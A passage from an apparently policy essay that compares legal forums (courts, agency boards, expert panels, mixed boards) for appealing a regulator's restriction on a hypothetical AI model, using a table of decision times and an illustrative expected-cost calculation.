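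Tern would have a much better chance of proving its point before an *agency board* of technical judges. Its engineers could submit their analysis and question the officials who designed the test. The board might suggest that both sides agree on a few methods published last month, too recently for the model to have read them, and run them with a larger budget. The result would be evidence about the disputed question. But Tern might never get a hearing if the agency's head could refuse to let the board take the case, as the patent office's Director can.

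In a *secret court*, the regulator would probably classify the ten methods as secret. Tern would then be unable to check whether the papers were in its model's training data, and would lose its best argument. The regulator might not find out either, because it doesn't have Tern's training data. An independent adviser with access to both the methods and the training data could compare them in an afternoon. But someone would have to request the comparison, and the court might hear only from the regulator, which would have no reason to request it.

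A *binding expert panel* could ignore the regulator's test and run its own. It would be the best forum for deciding whether a larger budget would have changed the result. But it could not design its test until the statute or the parties had settled what "invent" means.

A *mixed board* could deal with the whole dispute. The lawyers could explain the possible meanings of "invent", and the technical members could say which scores mattered under each meaning. If the board could order new tests, it could also settle the argument over the budget. But if a technical member believed that a larger budget always produces a big improvement, Tern would need a chance to respond before the vote.

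A mixed board looks best for this dispute if it can order new tests, nobody can keep the case from it, and it can finish while the answer still matters.

### Decision times and model releases

Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google had released four models in seven weeks that fall. Anthropic took about five months to go from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. The table lists these intervals alongside real decisions from each kind of forum. The example for the single-subject court is a 2025 tariff case, which the Court of International Trade decided in 44 days and the Federal Circuit in another 93.

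| Forum or release | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *Model releases* | *Four Google models, fall 2026* | *7 weeks* |
| Single-subject court | Tariff case, trial and first appeal, 2025 | 137 days |
| Secret court | Ruling on the NSA's cable collection, after the government admitted the problem, 2011 | About 5 months |
| *Model releases* | *Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, 2026* | *About 5 months* |
| Ordinary court | Anthropic's supply-chain case in the D.C. Circuit, 2026 | 200 days |
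| Agency board | Typical challenge at the Patent Trial and Appeal Board | About 18 months |
| Mixed board | Benpat appeal at the European Chemicals Agency | More than 20 months |
| Binding expert panel | Baglihar dam | 21 months |
| Binding expert panel | First findings of the C8 Science Panel | Nearly 7 years |

The forums that examine technical evidence more closely are generally slower, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. The tariff case raised a question of law with almost no technical evidence, and an ordinary patent appeal to the Federal Circuit usually takes more than a year. The C8 scientists had to do new studies of tens of thousands of people. No statute required the chemicals board to finish in two months, and an AI board with its testers and computing power ready might be much faster.

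Still, none of these technical forums would have decided Tern's appeal before Tern had a newer model to sell. The government would then need a new finding for that model, and Tern might have little reason to keep fighting the old finding.

### Comparing the forums by expected cost

One way to weigh accuracy against speed is to estimate what each forum would cost on average:

Expected cost = (chance of error × cost of that error) + (days of delay × cost per day)

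Wrongly restricting a harmless model and wrongly clearing a capable one have different costs, so each error needs its own calculation.

All the losses and error rates below are illustrative. Wrongly restricting a harmless model counts as a loss of 100 points, and wrongly clearing a capable one counts as a loss of 300. Each day that a harmless model is off the market during the appeal adds 0.2 points. The restriction stays in force during the appeal, so a delay adds no loss if the model is capable. The delays are rounded figures from the table of decision times, and the binding panel's delay is based on the Baglihar case.

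The error rates are guesses, based on the assumption that forums able to examine the test directly will clear harmless models more often than forums that defer to the regulator. The secret court clears harmless models least often because the developer can't see the test. It also wrongly clears capable models least often, because it seldom overrules the government.

| Forum | Wrongly restricts | Wrongly clears | Days | Cost if harmless, at that speed | Cost if harmless, in 60 days | Cost if capable |
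|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary court | 40% | 10% | 200 | 80 | 52 | 30 |
| Single-subject court | 35% | 10% | 137 | 62 | 47 | 30 |
| Agency board | 25% | 10% | 550 | 135 | 37 | 30 |
| Secret court | 60% | 5% | 150 | 90 | 72 | 15 |
| Binding expert panel | 20% | 10% | 640 | 148 | 32 | 30 |
| Mixed board | 15% | 10% | 610 | 137 | 27 | 30 |

For example, the ordinary court wrongly restricts 40% of harmless models. Each error carries a penalty of 100 points, so the average is 40 points per harmless model, and the 200 days the court takes add another 40.

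Delay changes the ranking most. At their historical speeds, all three courts cost less than all three expert bodies when the model is harmless. If every forum had to decide in 60 days, all three expert bodies would cost less than the courts. The error rates are the same in both columns.

The formula also shows how much extra delay a gain in accuracy can justify. The mixed board's rate of wrongly restricting harmless models is 25 percentage points lower than the ordinary court's. That saves 25 points, the same number that 125 days of delay would add. If the court takes 200 days, the board is the better choice as long as it finishes within 325 days. The chemicals board took nearly twice that long over benpat.

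These results depend on keeping the restriction in force during the appeal. If the model stayed on sale, a slow forum would not harm the developer of a harmless model, but it would do great harm if the model were capable. At 0.6 points a day, a capable model on sale for 610 days would add 366 points, more than wrongly clearing it would. A short deadline would therefore matter even more under a law that automatically suspends restrictions during an appeal than under one that leaves them in force.

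The choice of forum also depends on how harmful it is to clear a dangerous model. Suppose that after the regulator's finding there is a 30% chance that the model has the capability. A mixed board that decides in 60 days then causes about 28 points of harm on average. Having no appeal would cause 70, because every harmless model would stay restricted. These figures treat wrongly clearing a capable model as three times as bad as wrongly restricting a harmless one. If it were more than about 17 times as bad, having no appeal would cause less harm than the board.

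Someone who fears that automated research could lead to human extinction, as Scher and colleagues do, would put the ratio far above 17. Even then, Congress might not need to abolish appeals. The mixed board in this example wrongly clears one capable model in ten, and Congress could lower that rate by requiring stronger evidence before the board lifts a restriction. More harmless models would then stay off the market.

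The table also leaves out models that the regulator itself wrongly clears, since no developer will appeal a decision in its favor. Suppose the regulator misses 10% of capable models. The average loss is then 30 points per capable model examined, and none of the six forums would reduce it. An independent office with the right to appeal could reduce that loss by 15 points if it got half of the mistakes corrected. In these figures, that is as much as the difference between the best and worst forums for a capable model.
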